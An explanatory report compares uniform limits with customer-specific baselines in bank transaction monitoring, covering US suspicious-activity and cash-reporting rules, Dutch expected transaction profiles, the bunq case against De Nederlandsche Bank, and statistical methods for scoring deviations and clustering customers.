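# Customer-specific baselines and uniform limits in transaction monitoring

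## What does transaction monitoring look for, and why would one limit not do for everyone?

Money laundering is disguising criminal proceeds as lawful money. Banks look for it through transaction monitoring, which means checking customers' payments and cash movements for signs of crime, usually after the transactions have happened. A bank can set a uniform limit, which is one fixed amount, count or rate for every customer, and examine whatever exceeds it. It can also keep an expected-activity baseline for each customer, which is a record of the amounts, frequency and kinds of transaction it expects from that customer, and examine whatever departs from the record. A single system can do both. Companies that run autonomous AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, face a similar choice between one cap for every agent and a baseline for each, and banks have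 dealt with that choice for much longer.

The American rules grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records and send certain reports to the government. Banks meet these duties mainly through two kinds of report, according to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), a chapter of the examiners' manual written by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. A Currency Transaction Report records a large movement of cash, and a suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank files when it suspects crime. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.

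### From a transaction to a report

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which the US banking agencies agree on how to examine banks, also has a manual. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* divides the whole process into five parts: identifying unusual activity, managing alerts, deciding whether to report, completing and filing the report, and watching for activity that continues afterwards.

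A bank can learn of unusual activity in several ways. A teller may notice something odd and refer it to the compliance staff. Law enforcement may ask about a customer, for example through a grand jury subpoena, which should prompt the bank to review that customer's account but does not by itself require the bank to file a report. A monitoring system may also produce an alert, which flags a customer or transaction for a person to review.

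An investigator then tries to find out whether the activity makes sense by looking at the account, what the bank has learned about the customer (bankers call this customer due diligence), and outside sources such as news searches. The investigator writes down a conclusion and a recommendation, and one official or a committee makes the final decision. FFIEC calls this decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to test how the bank decides, not to reargue individual cases. The bank need only describe, as well as it can, what looked wrong, because proving a crime is the job of law enforcement.

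A bank has 30 calendar days from its initial detection of the facts to file a suspicious activity report, and up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. FFIEC warns against counting from the moment the alert appears. A house sale, an inheritance or a gift can bring in a sum that looks nothing like the account's usual traffic. A system that flags such a payment is working properly, but the payment may well be harmless, and the filing period starts only once somebody has reviewed it and judged it suspicious. After filing, the bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years, must not let the customer learn that the report exists, and reports again if the activity continues. FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction.

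### The legal test

A bank must file a report when a transaction, or several together, comes to at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the problems the regulation lists. The money may come from crime, or the customer may be trying to hide its source. The customer may have arranged the transaction to evade the Act, for instance by structuring, which means splitting cash into sums just under a reporting limit. Or the transaction may have no apparent lawful purpose, or may be "not the sort in which the particular customer would normally be expected to engage". In these last two cases, the bank must file only if it has looked into the facts and still knows of no reasonable explanation. The rule appears in *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* in eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, as of August 2026.

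The words "the particular customer" make the individual the standard of comparison, so a bank needs some idea of what this customer does, not just what customers in general do. The same wording appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2002), so lawmakers did not add it to suit modern software.

Under this clause, a bank does not have to report a departure from a customer's baseline if it has a reasonable explanation. If a student deposits $6,000 and shows the bank the bill of sale for a car, the bank probably has one. However, a payment that fits a customer's habits still requires a report if the bank has reason to suspect that the money comes from drug sales. The regulation does not specify how a bank should form its expectations. A manager's knowledge of the customers might be enough at a small bank, but a large bank has to record its expectations, and forming them for a new customer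 is a problem in itself.

The test also includes a uniform limit, the $5,000 floor, though a bank may report smaller sums voluntarily. For criminal violations that the bank detects, FFIEC lists a floor of $5,000 where the bank can identify a suspect and $25,000 where it cannot. There is no minimum where the offender is a bank insider. The American rules therefore combine fixed amounts with judgments about individuals.

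### Reporting limits, alert thresholds and caps

People often speak of a $10,000 limit in banking without saying whether going over it means that the bank sends the government a routine report, the bank's own staff review the transaction, or the payment fails.

Under eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, US financial institutions must report each cash transaction of more than $10,000. The report is routine, so the customer need not have done anything unusual, and the transaction still goes through. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, a bank must also add up the cash transactions it knows of by or for the same person across its domestic branches, and treat them as one if the total paid in or the total withdrawn exceeds $10,000 in a business day. Someone who deposits $4,000 at each of three branches in one business day has therefore made a reportable deposit of $12,000.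 A $6,000 deposit and a $6,000 withdrawal would not be reportable, because deposits and withdrawals are totalled separately. Some regular users of cash can obtain exemptions.

A transaction near this limit is not in itself suspicious. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve and other agencies stated in published answers to banks' questions that a transaction at or near $10,000 does not require a SAR without information that the customer meant to evade reporting. The limit also varies by place. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses Along the Southwest* (2026) explains that in September 2026 FinCEN renewed an order for designated areas of Texas and New Mexico, which requires money services businesses, such as currency exchangers and check cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more.

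An alert threshold is a value above which the bank flags activity for an investigator to review but does not stop it. The bank sets its own thresholds, can change them, and can have dozens for different products and patterns. Using the legal reporting limit of $10,000 as the threshold is a poor choice. As FFIEC explains, a structuring filter that flags only daily cash above $10,000 misses people who keep each deposit slightly below the limit, as those who structure their deposits commonly do.

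A cap is a limit that blocks transactions, such as the daily maximum at a cash machine. Blocking is separate from reporting, and a bank may do either without the other. According to FFIEC, law enforcement sometimes asks a bank to keep a suspect's account open, and the bank makes the final decision. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* (2026) summarizes a joint statement of September 2026 in which five agencies confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it rejected a deposit because of suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal whether a SAR exists. A mistaken block can leave someone unable to pay the rent, whereas a mistaken alert takes up an investigator's time, and the customer may never know of it if the matter ends there.

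The reporting limits may soon change. In January 2026 the House Financial Services Committee voted 30 to 24 for a bill to raise the cash limit to $30,000, adjust it for inflation every five years, and raise certain SAR floors, including one from $5,000 to $10,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). The American Bankers Association, which publishes the journal, supports the bill. The cash limit was still $10,000 in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the committee that he was considering both higher thresholds and "giving credit to institutions for the duration that they have known their clients". He offered no figures or timetable, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. If the Treasury does this, the reporting limits will begin to depend on how long a bank has known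 its customer.

### What the monitoring systems do

In the simplest arrangement that FFIEC describes, staff review software-generated reports on large items, wire transfers, cash activity and sharp changes in balance. Management usually sets a dollar threshold for each report. Even with these reports, a bank can do better than a single $10,000 threshold by looking for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, or for customers whose deposits of about $3,000 add up to $30,000 over 15 days. FFIEC calls this manual work "transaction monitoring" and the automated kind "surveillance monitoring", although "transaction monitoring" commonly refers to both.

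Rule-based systems apply many such tests at once. Each test, called a scenario, looks for one pattern and has one or more alert thresholds. A bank can run one scenario on all its retail customers and a finer one on those who receive their wages by direct deposit. It can also compare transactions with an individual customer's profile, so a rule-based system need not apply the same limits to everyone. For example, the rule "flag any month in which cash exceeds three times this customer's usual monthly amount" is fixed, but the dollar amount that triggers it varies by customer.

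Adaptive systems, which FFIEC calls "intelligent", compare transactions with the account's own history or with a peer group, meaning customers with similar characteristics or behaviour. Their store of information grows as transactions accumulate. FFIEC warns that comparison with an account's own history can miss a problem. A business that cashes checks, for example, should normally withdraw currency to give to its clients. If it has always deposited large amounts of currency instead, its latest deposit matches its history, even though that history should worry the bank. Comparison with other check cashers would show that the deposits are unusual.

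Large banks, banks with many locations and banks with many higher-risk customers typically automate their monitoring. The FFIEC expects a bank's monitoring system to suit its risks, and expects management to be able to explain the thresholds and test them periodically.

### A shop and a student

Suppose a bank's only alert rule is to flag any customer who deposits more than $10,000 in cash in a month. One customer is a shop that deposits $60,000 every month. Another is a student who usually deposits $300 a month and one month deposits $6,000.

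The shop sets off an alert every month for its usual deposits, while the student never sets one off, even though the student's deposits have grown twentyfold. The student's $6,000 is above the $5,000 floor for suspicious activity reports, so the bank would have to file one if it had reason to suspect something. But nobody at the bank looks, because the alert threshold is higher. If the new $10,000 floor in the House committee's bill applied here, the bank would not have to report the student's month even if it were suspicious. The cash report does not fill the gap, because it covers daily totals. The student's $6,000 would not trigger one even as a single deposit, and neither would the shop's takings if it deposited them daily, at around $2,400 each time.

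Changing the threshold does not help. The bank would have to set it below $6,000 to flag the student, but at $60,000 or more to avoid flagging the shop. Any threshold on the amount that flags the student also flags the shop, because the shop's amount is larger.

Separate thresholds for businesses and individuals only partly solve this problem. A $5,000 threshold for individuals would flag the student, but it would also flag a waiter who deposits $5,500 in tips every month. Dividing customers into finer groups reduces the problem each time, and the finest division gives each customer a separate baseline. If the bank expects $60,000 from the shop and $300 from the student, the shop's deposits look normal and the student's stand out.

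This is a strong argument for customer-specific baselines, but the example assumes that the shop is honest. If the owner has been mixing drug money with the shop's takings since the account opened, $60,000 is the normal figure, and a baseline drawn from past deposits will not flag it. A uniform threshold would at least have prompted someone to review the deposits. The student's money, meanwhile, may simply have come from selling a car.

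### Two ways to count false alarms

A baseline's value depends partly on how many honest customers it flags, which banks and their suppliers can describe with two measures that sound alike. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate customers or transactions that the system flags. The false alert share is the share of alerts that turn out to be legitimate. Honest customers vastly outnumber launderers, so most alerts can be false even when the system flags only a tiny fraction of honest customers.

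These measures also depend on whether they count customers or alerts. Over a year, the honest shop counts once in a false positive rate based on customers but adds twelve alerts to the false alert share. If the bank stopped flagging the shop, the false positive rate would barely change, but the false alert share could fall noticeably.

Activity described as "legitimate" here may still be criminal. A bank does not have to establish whether a crime took place, so it often knows only that its investigator closed the alert without a report, and the investigator can be wrong. Neither number counts the customers the system should have flagged but did not, such as a student whose $6,000 was criminal money.

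## How does a bank decide what to expect of a new customer?

When a new customer opens an account, the bank has no past transactions to learn from. It can ask the customer what to expect, which gives it a declared expectation, such as a shopkeeper's statement that she will pay in about $60,000 in cash each month. It can also infer an expectation from the customer's type, the product and the behaviour of similar customers, as when it assumes that a student's account will take in a few hundred dollars a month. Authorities in the United States and the Netherlands have both had to decide whether a bank may rely on inference without asking, and the Dutch dispute went to court.

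### From the application form to expected transactions

A new customer first has to show who they are. Individuals give a name, date of birth, address and identification number. A company opening its first account at a US bank generally also names each person who owns 25% or more of it and one person who runs it, according to FinCEN's reissued answers on customer due diligence (2026). Dutch banks record much the same, along with a company's legal form, country of incorporation and business activities, according to the Dutch Banking Association's *Expected Transaction Profile (ETP)*, guidance from May 2023. They also check applicants against sanctions lists and look for politically exposed persons (people in prominent public positions and their close relatives).

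The bank then finds out what the account is for, which the rules call the purpose and intended nature of the relationship. Depending on the risk, it may ask where the customer's money comes from and which countries they deal with. It uses all this to assess how risky the customer is.

These facts only help with monitoring once the bank has turned them into something it can compare with transactions. The Dutch Banking Association suggests recording the total incoming and outgoing volume, the cross-border volume, the volume to and from high-risk countries, and the number of transactions. It also suggests separating cash, non-cash and crypto transactions.

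Suppose the owner of the shop in the earlier example expects, when she applies for an account, to sell $900,000 of goods a year, 80% of it for cash. That comes to $720,000 in cash a year, or $60,000 a month. If she deposits her takings on each of 25 trading days, the bank should expect 25 deposits a month of about $2,400. All her suppliers are local, so it should expect no foreign payments. That expectation matters as much as the amounts, because a $2,000 transfer from abroad would depart from the profile even though it is small compared with the shop's takings.

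The student would probably answer fewer questions. The bank knows the applicant's age and the type of account, and it can look at how its other student customers use their accounts. In both cases the bank would normally write down a range of expected activity, then decide separately how far outside that range a customer must go to trigger an alert.

### What FinCEN expects of American banks

Since May 2018, the Customer Due Diligence Rule has required US banks to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship and to develop a customer risk profile. FinCEN began publishing answers to banks' questions about the rule in 2016 and combined them into one document in May 2026.

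Two of FinCEN's answers seem to conflict. In 2018, it advised banks to build a baseline from what they learn at account opening, such as the customer's expected use of wire transfers and typical number of deposits in a month. In 2020, it said that the rule does not categorically require banks to collect information about expected activity from every customer. FinCEN left both answers unchanged in 2026.

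A bank must understand its relationship with every customer and account, but how much it needs to ask depends on risk. FinCEN accepts that for some lower-risk customers, the bank can form a baseline from the type of customer, account or service, without asking the customer. Its clearest example is a safe deposit box, whose purpose is self-evident, so the bank needs no further paperwork.

FinCEN also treats a customer's statement of its expected account activity as useful additional information when the customer worries the bank. For example, a bank might suspect that a company's important shareholders each hold less than 25% and so escape the ownership check. The bank could ask about smaller shareholders, but if it concludes that their names would not reduce the risk, FinCEN allows it to monitor the company more closely or ask about its expected account activity instead.

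One weakness of this approach is that the bank rates a customer as low-risk before seeing any transactions, using the same basic facts that supply the baseline. A launderer who opens an ordinary student account therefore gets both a low-risk rating and the baseline of an ordinary student. The American legal test concerns "the particular customer", but an inferred baseline initially describes a typical customer. FinCEN expects a bank to update the information if monitoring turns up a relevant change, but the monitoring may not detect it.

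### The Dutch expected transaction profile

Dutch banks call an expected-activity baseline an expected transaction profile. The Dutch Banking Association defines it as the expected transaction pattern of a client or a group of similar clients. The "Industry Baseline" label on the association's guidance refers to a common approach for banks, not to a customer's baseline.

The Association describes five ways of detecting unusual transactions and counts only two of them as using a profile.

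| Detection method | How it works | Uses a profile? |
|---|---|---|
| Manual monitoring | Staff look for clear departures from what they expect of a client | Yes |
| Automated scenarios based on a profile | Software flags behaviour outside the limits the bank has set for a client group | Yes |
| Scenarios tuned for specific client groups | The same rule has different thresholds for different groups, such as different cash thresholds among small and medium-sized businesses | No |
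| Scenarios for specific signs of crime | Software looks for a known pattern, such as many small payments that add up to a large one | No |
| Advanced models | Software uses machine learning, network analysis or similar methods to find departures from common patterns | No |

A bank monitors against an expectation when it records in advance what it expects of a client and then explicitly compares that with what the client does. Machine-learning models also detect unusual activity, and can group clients to do so, but the bank has not stated an expectation beforehand. The distinction is less clear for thresholds tuned to a client group. If a bank sets a monthly cash threshold for supermarkets, it has presumably considered how much cash supermarkets handle, which is close to stating an expectation. The Association accepts that such thresholds and stated expectations may overlap.

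A Dutch bank can group its clients and work out a profile for each group instead of for each client. For individuals, the Association suggests grouping by age, place of residence, assets, type of relationship, products held and length of relationship. For companies, it suggests industry, size, legal form, residency, products and length of relationship. The bank may ask new clients about their expected transactions but does not have to, and can derive the profile from client data and later behaviour. One of the Association's reasons is that clients would otherwise have the burden of repeatedly supplying sensitive information that the bank could work out for itself or find in open sources.

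Because the bank bases its expectations of an individual on the group, this method depends on the group's members being alike. The Association gives minors as an example of a suitable group. A bank can identify them by age and account type, and calculate averages and standard deviations (a measure of how widely the figures spread) from their transactions. If a child's account shows foreign transactions above what the bank expects of the group, the software produces an alert.

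The bank puts the supermarket in a group of mid-sized supermarkets, which has a profile. However, the alert comes from a scenario with a cash threshold adjusted for that type of business, so by the Association's definition the bank has not used the profile for detection. The investigator uses it afterwards to help judge whether the month's cash is unusual. A profile can also clear a client in this way. The Association describes someone who regularly sends €50 to €500 to a high-risk country to support family, as others in the same group do. Since the payments fit the group's profile, the bank need not carry out extra checks on them.

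The Association uses a cash pool, which links the accounts of companies in the same corporate group, as its example of a client for which no profile is feasible. The companies do different kinds of business, and the size and number of transfers depend on many things. The pool fits no client group, and an individual profile would not help either. The bank has to record why it has no profile and use other scenarios and models. Other clients also fit no group, but the bank can still describe their behaviour and write an individual profile for them.

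A bank can miss crime even when it compares a customer with a good group, because a launderer may behave normally in every respect the group's profile covers. In another of the Association's cases, a retired person with average assets, whose child is a politician or other prominent person, splits a sum into many small payments. The bank catches this with a scenario that looks for split payments, not with the profile of retired clients.

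### bunq and its "regular user profile"

bunq is a Dutch online bank whose customers use it through an app. It gave each new customer a "regular user profile", which might assume an age of 18 to 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. bunq used customer data and artificial intelligence to arrive at the profile, and the vast majority of its customers fell within it, according to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, a law firm's account of the case.

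De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank and banking supervisor, examined bunq in November 2018 and objected that giving everyone the same profile did not establish why a particular person wanted an account. According to Computable, a Dutch technology publication, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer that question. bunq replied that it could gather the information in other ways, for instance by analysing the data the app sends when someone applies. In July 2019 DNB formally instructed bunq to change its practice.

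DNB's criticism had some merit, because the regular user profile describes bunq's customers in general and so works much like a uniform limit on the first day. If the student in the earlier example banked with bunq, the profile might not reveal the sudden jump in deposits, since the student is the right age and the deposits could stay within bunq's figures for payments and balance. But if bunq had asked what the account was for, the student would probably have said something like "living expenses", which would not have given the bank an expected amount either. A launderer would probably give the same answer.

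bunq objected to the instruction, lost, and went to court, which banks in the Netherlands seldom do with their supervisor. The Rotterdam court found partly in its favour, both sides appealed, and on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal gave its ruling. The Dutch anti-money laundering act requires a bank to establish the purpose and intended nature of a relationship, but the tribunal held that it does not prescribe a method. bunq could therefore establish the purpose from its profile, and could use that purpose in its ongoing monitoring.

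Much of the ruling was based on what DNB had failed to prove. DNB had not explained why a bank could learn which services a business customer needed only by asking, or shown that data analysis and statistics gave bunq too little information about private customers. The tribunal did not have to decide whether bunq's profile caught more launderers than asking customers would have, so the ruling establishes that the law permits the method but gives little evidence of how well it works.

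bunq also lost on several points. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) lists the breaches that the tribunal upheld: bunq had not properly investigated the source of customers' money, established who ultimately owned its business customers, or followed the rules for politically exposed persons. A profile of the regular user is of little help with any of these, since they concern facts about one customer that do not follow from what most customers do. bunq (2022) nevertheless announced a "historic" win, and on the question of method it had won.

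DNB had also fined bunq twice in 2020 for breaches of the same act. It reduced the fines after the ruling, and in August 2023 the Rotterdam court ordered an 85% cut because the mistakes were much less serious than DNB had claimed, according to DutchNews' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023). In a phone call that September, each side indicated that it would not appeal if the other did not.

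### The €2.6 million fine

While the litigation continued, DNB was checking whether bunq had corrected its practices, and in 2022 it examined the bank again. It fined bunq €2.6 million in May 2025 and published the fine that August. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq had not properly monitored four high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022.

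The fine concerns a different legal duty from the one bunq had won on in 2022. That ruling allowed a bank to choose how it established the purpose of an account. The fine was for failing to check afterwards that transactions matched what the bank knew of the customer. The four files therefore do not show that the regular user profile was unlawful, but three of them show how a bank's expectations of a customer can fail.

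The director of one corporate customer told bunq that the company traded flowers, buying from Dutch, Ecuadorian, Kenyan, Israeli and Colombian suppliers and selling in Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. bunq recorded an expected volume of €20,000 to €40,000 a month. Within months the volume was unusually high and the monitoring system was producing many alerts, so bunq asked the company about its plans. The company said it now expected about €1.5 million a month, between 37 and 75 times the original range. An analyst noted "very high amount but their connections with suppliers justify it" and proposed closing the matter, and a colleague agreed.

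DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025), the decision that imposed the fine, lists what bunq could have noticed. The customer had first named suppliers in five countries, but its new list consisted almost entirely of Dutch firms. The account showed no payments to or from Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia or Israel, but many large transactions with companies the customer had never mentioned, and large round sums with vague descriptions. The file also contained nothing about the owner's wealth. Round sums can be innocent in this trade, where Eastern European buyers often pay in advance, but DNB thought bunq still had to look into them.

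The monitoring system produced alerts in this case, as it should have, but the analyst let the customer replace the original expectation instead of using it to question the customer. If a bank accepts a new figure without evidence whenever a customer exceeds the old one, it will never catch anyone by comparing their activity with the baseline.

Another customer, a girl under 18, triggered no alerts. bunq maintained that her cash withdrawals were on average within the expected profile and that her volumes were not striking enough to set off the system. In its decision on bunq's objection to the fine, *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), DNB answered that the total volume was far too high for a child, whatever the cash figure. After an outside party warned it of possible dating fraud, bunq blocked the account, asked for an explanation, accepted the girl's evidence and closed its inquiry. It later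 ended the relationship, reported her to the Dutch Financial Intelligence Unit and built extra monitoring rules for minors. The Association uses minors as its example of a group that suits a profile, so this failure came from not having the right comparison in place, since an adult's volume of traffic looks wrong on a child's account even without an individual forecast.

The third customer traded in second-hand luxury watches and jewellery in Germany. In one of bunq's records, its expected volume was €1 million to €5 million a month, and in another it was €350,000 to €1 million. A month of €3 million would be within the first range but three times the maximum of the second. The trader's volume could also rise fivefold without leaving the first range. DNB did not understand why the records differed, but its main complaint was that bunq had assessed the many alerts on this customer superficially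 and had not considered the risks together.

The four files cannot show how often bunq's methods failed, because DNB picked files that stood out in the data from customers whom bunq itself had classified as high-risk. bunq correctly objected that the files were unrepresentative, but DNB had good reason to choose files where monitoring mattered most. bunq also argued that no monitoring system is watertight and that DNB had agreed in the 2023 phone call not to punish earlier conduct. DNB rejected these objections in October 2025, and bunq appealed in November.

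Two of these customers had their own expected figures on file, and one of them had two sets. bunq had individual expectations in those cases, but nobody checked whether they were consistent or what it meant when the customer departed from them.

### Is it better to ask or to infer?

A declared expectation is available from the first day and is specific to the customer. It can also include details that a group average cannot, such as the names of suppliers. But the customer may lie, and can do so easily. Someone who plans to launder €50,000 a month through a café can say that the café expects to take €60,000.

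Honest customers' estimates can be wrong too, because many of them are guessing. A first-time café owner who tells the bank to expect €10,000 a month, then takes €25,000 because the café is popular, will look suspicious. If the bank freezes the account or sends a string of questions, other owners may learn to name a higher figure. Honest and dishonest customers alike could then declare generous ranges, and the bank would learn little from the declarations.

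However, a false declaration can be useful. The flower trader's missing payments to Kenya and Ecuador were informative only because its director had claimed suppliers there. If the bank had only inferred that the company imported flowers, it would have had no statement to compare the payments with. To benefit, the bank needs to ask for details it can check later, such as countries and trading partners, and then check them. These details are harder to make up or revise than a monthly total alone.

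An inferred expectation is harder for the customer to manipulate, though a launderer can still choose to look like a student or a supermarket. It requires no effort from honest customers, and it reflects what similar people have done rather than what they think they will do. But at the outset the bank knows only that its new customer resembles those people. The comparison becomes less informative as the group becomes more mixed, and it is uninformative for something like a cash pool.

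Like the Association, DNB found private customers easier to group than businesses when it chose files for its 2022 examination of bunq. It built a profile of each private customer from bunq's data and used a statistical method to find those whose behaviour was unusual. Business customers came from different sectors and were hard to compare, so staff went through their data by hand, looking at things such as turnover and transactions with high-risk countries. The supervisor could draw on past transactions, which made its task easier than forming an expectation of a new customer.

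A customer's own estimate and a group profile can check each other. If the café owner's declared €60,000 is four times what nearby cafés of the same size take, the bank has a reason to ask for evidence before the first deposit. If a group profile suggests €15,000 and the owner can show a contract to supply a large office, the bank has a documented reason to expect more. For an ordinary private account, asking for figures probably adds little, so long as the group is narrow enough to separate a child from an adult. The bank should ask for them when a business trades abroad or uses a lot of cash. No one in the bunq litigation compared the methods, so this advice rests on reasoning and a few bad cases rather than measured results.

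### The European rule from 2027

The Dutch rules that the tribunal interpreted implement an EU directive. The directive requires banks to assess the purpose and intended nature of a customer relationship and, "as appropriate", to obtain information on it. EU guidelines already suggest asking about the number, size and frequency of transactions, but as one of the extra measures a bank may take with higher-risk customers.

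The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024) will apply directly in all member states from 10 July 2027. Article 25 requires a bank to understand the purpose and intended nature of a relationship before it begins. Where necessary, the bank must obtain information on the economic rationale, the estimated amount of the planned activities, the source and destination of the money, and the customer's business or occupation. This makes the estimated amount part of the ordinary rule, whereas previously it appeared mainly in guidance on riskier customers.

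The words "where necessary" leave the main question open, since they do not require a bank to collect an estimate from every customer. Article 33 goes further for low-risk customers, allowing a bank to collect less information about the purpose of the relationship or to infer that purpose from the type of transactions or relationship. This is close to what FinCEN permits for accounts whose purpose is self-evident, and it would support much of what bunq argued.

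bunq, however, gave its regular user profile to every new customer. Under the Regulation, a bank that wanted to infer the purpose of an account in this way would first have to justify treating the customer as low-risk, on the strength of what it knew before the customer had made a single payment.

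## How is a deviation measured against a customer's past and against similar customers?

Once a customer has used an account for a while, the bank can compare the account's activity with what it expected, based on either the customer's own past or similar customers. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe this comparison as the basis of the statistical tools for finding fraud. The bank gives more unusual activity a higher score and investigates the highest scores. Bolton and Hand stress that statistics alone can seldom establish that somebody committed fraud.

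### Four ways to score a payment

The simplest measure is the ratio to a moving average:

ratio = this month's amount ÷ average of the previous months

The bank compares a customer's current deposits with their usual deposits over a set number of past months, such as six, and moves this window forward each month. A student who usually deposits $300 and now deposits $6,000 has a ratio of current to usual deposits of 20, while a shop that deposits its usual $60,000 has a ratio of 1.

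The bank should leave the current month out of the average. If it averaged the student's last three months including the unusual one, the average would be $2,200 and the ratio only 2.7. The bank needs a minimum amount too, because a customer who goes from $10 to $200 also has a ratio of 20, and an account with no earlier deposits has no ratio. A toy shop will look unusual every December unless the bank compares it with the previous December. Slow growth is harder to deal with, since the average grows along with the deposits.

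A ratio also does not reflect how much a customer's deposits normally vary. Suppose one customer deposited €9,000, €10,000 and €11,000 over three months, and another deposited €6,000, €10,000 and €14,000. Both average €10,000. If each now deposits €14,000, both have a ratio of 1.4, although the second customer deposited that much in one of the three months and the first deposited at most €11,000.

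The standard score corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation. To calculate it, the bank subtracts the average from each past month, squares the differences, adds them up, divides by the number of months minus one, and takes the square root. For the steady customer the differences are −€1,000, 0 and €1,000, so the standard deviation is €1,000. For the other customer it is €4,000. Then:

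standard score = (this month's amount − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The steady customer scores +4 and the variable one +1. Three months are too few to rely on, but the calculation is the same with 24 months.

If a customer's monthly amounts followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, only about one month in 740 would score above +3, but amounts of money rarely do. *Optimizing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring Systems Using SAS® Analytical Tools* (Herhold, Overton and Hale, 2017) examined 10 million transactions by 150,000 customers. For almost every type of transaction, the distribution was right-skewed, meaning that most customers had low monthly averages and a few had very high ones. One customer's monthly amounts can be skewed in the same way, and a single large amount raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which makes later large amounts look ordinary.

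For example, a café's last seven monthly cash deposits might be €2,000, €3,000, €3,000, €4,000, €5,000, €6,000 and €40,000, the last one high because the owner sold a van for cash. The mean is €9,000 and the standard deviation is about €13,700. A new deposit of €20,000 would have a standard score of only +0.8.

A score based on the median, which is the middle value when the amounts are in order, avoids this. The bank finds the median (€4,000), then how far each month is from it, ignoring the sign (€2,000, €1,000, €1,000, 0, €1,000, €2,000 and €36,000). The median of those distances is €1,000, which statisticians call the median absolute deviation. Then:

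median-based score = 0.6745 × (this month's amount − median) ÷ median absolute deviation

The constant 0.6745 puts the result on roughly the same scale as a standard score when the amounts follow a normal distribution. The café's €20,000 now scores +10.8, because the van no longer affects the comparison.

However, this score is not always better. If an employer pays someone exactly €2,500 every month, the median absolute deviation is zero and the bank cannot divide by it. If someone receives a large bonus every March, earlier bonuses do not affect the median, so the score will be high every year. The bank can instead take logarithms of the amounts before calculating a standard score, so that a rise from €1,000 to €2,000 counts the same as one from €50,000 to €100,000. That suits businesses of very different sizes, but the bank must first adjust any months with no deposits.

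The fourth measure uses only a customer's rank within a group:

percentile = 100 × members with a smaller amount ÷ members in the group

A supermarket that deposits more cash than 190 of the 200 supermarkets in its group is at the 95th percentile. Williams's *Peer Relativity Profiling Index* describes a similar index that scores members by rank, from 0.01 for the lowest to 99.9 for the highest. An analyst can calculate it separately for each category of customer.

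A percentile is easy for an investigator to understand, and skewed amounts do not distort it. But it does not show how far a customer is from the rest of the group. If the second-highest supermarket deposits €80,000, the highest gets the same percentile whether it deposits €81,000 or €8 million. A bank that flags everyone above the 99th percentile will also flag about 1% of the group every month, even when nobody did anything unusual.

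### Putting customers into groups

The standard score and the median-based score work equally well for comparing a customer with a group of similar customers. The bank replaces the customer's past months with the other customers' amounts for the same month, so the result depends heavily on who is in the group.

A bank can group customers by known attributes, such as industry or age, as the Dutch Banking Association suggests. It can also group them by how they came to the account. Bolton and Hand note that people with their first credit card tend to use it tentatively at first, while people who transfer a debt from another card do not, so a bank that grouped all new cardholders together would misjudge both.

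The alternative is clustering, in which software groups customers by behaviour. A common method is k-means, where k is the number of groups. Vic Rayward-Smith sets out the steps in an article in Expert Update's *Special Issue on the 2nd UK KDD Workshop* (2006):

1. Choose k customers as the starting centres.
2. Assign every customer to the nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the customers assigned to it.
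4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.

The aim is to make the following total as small as possible:

total = sum, over all customers, of (distance from the customer to the centre of its group)²

The method finds a good solution near its starting point, which may not be the best one, so different starting customers can produce different groups. The bank also has to choose k.

The distance between two customers depends on the units of each measure. Suppose shop A deposits €60,000 a month in 25 deposits, shop B deposits €60,000 in 1,000 deposits, and shop C deposits €62,000 in 25 deposits. C is more like A than B is. But in raw numbers, A differs from B by 975 and from C by 2,000, so the software would treat B as the closer match. The usual solution is to convert each measure to standard scores first. If the standard deviation is €20,000 for amounts and 100 for the number of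 deposits, A is 9.75 standard deviations from B and 0.1 from C.

Another solution is to divide each measure by its range, from lowest to highest, but one extreme value can make all the other customers look nearly identical. Rayward-Smith warns that this can happen in databases that use 999 to mean "missing". He also warns about measures that move together. If a bank includes total cash, the number of cash deposits and the largest cash deposit, cash counts roughly three times and will dominate the groups. One remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how strongly the measures vary together.

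Herhold and colleagues, consultants demonstrating a software company's products, combined the two approaches. They added up each customer's transactions by type and month, leaving out balance inquiries, fees and adjustments, which have no bearing on laundering. They separated commercial from personal customers, converted the personal customers' figures to standard scores, and used k-means to divide those customers into five groups. One group took in more cash and sent less by wire than another, so a bank would probably want different limits for each.

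The consultants also warned that a clustering probably needs more work if one group contains a large share of the customers, as one of their own five groups did. Such a group tends to hold everybody who did not stand out in any way, so knowing that a customer belongs to it is little help in judging how that customer should behave.

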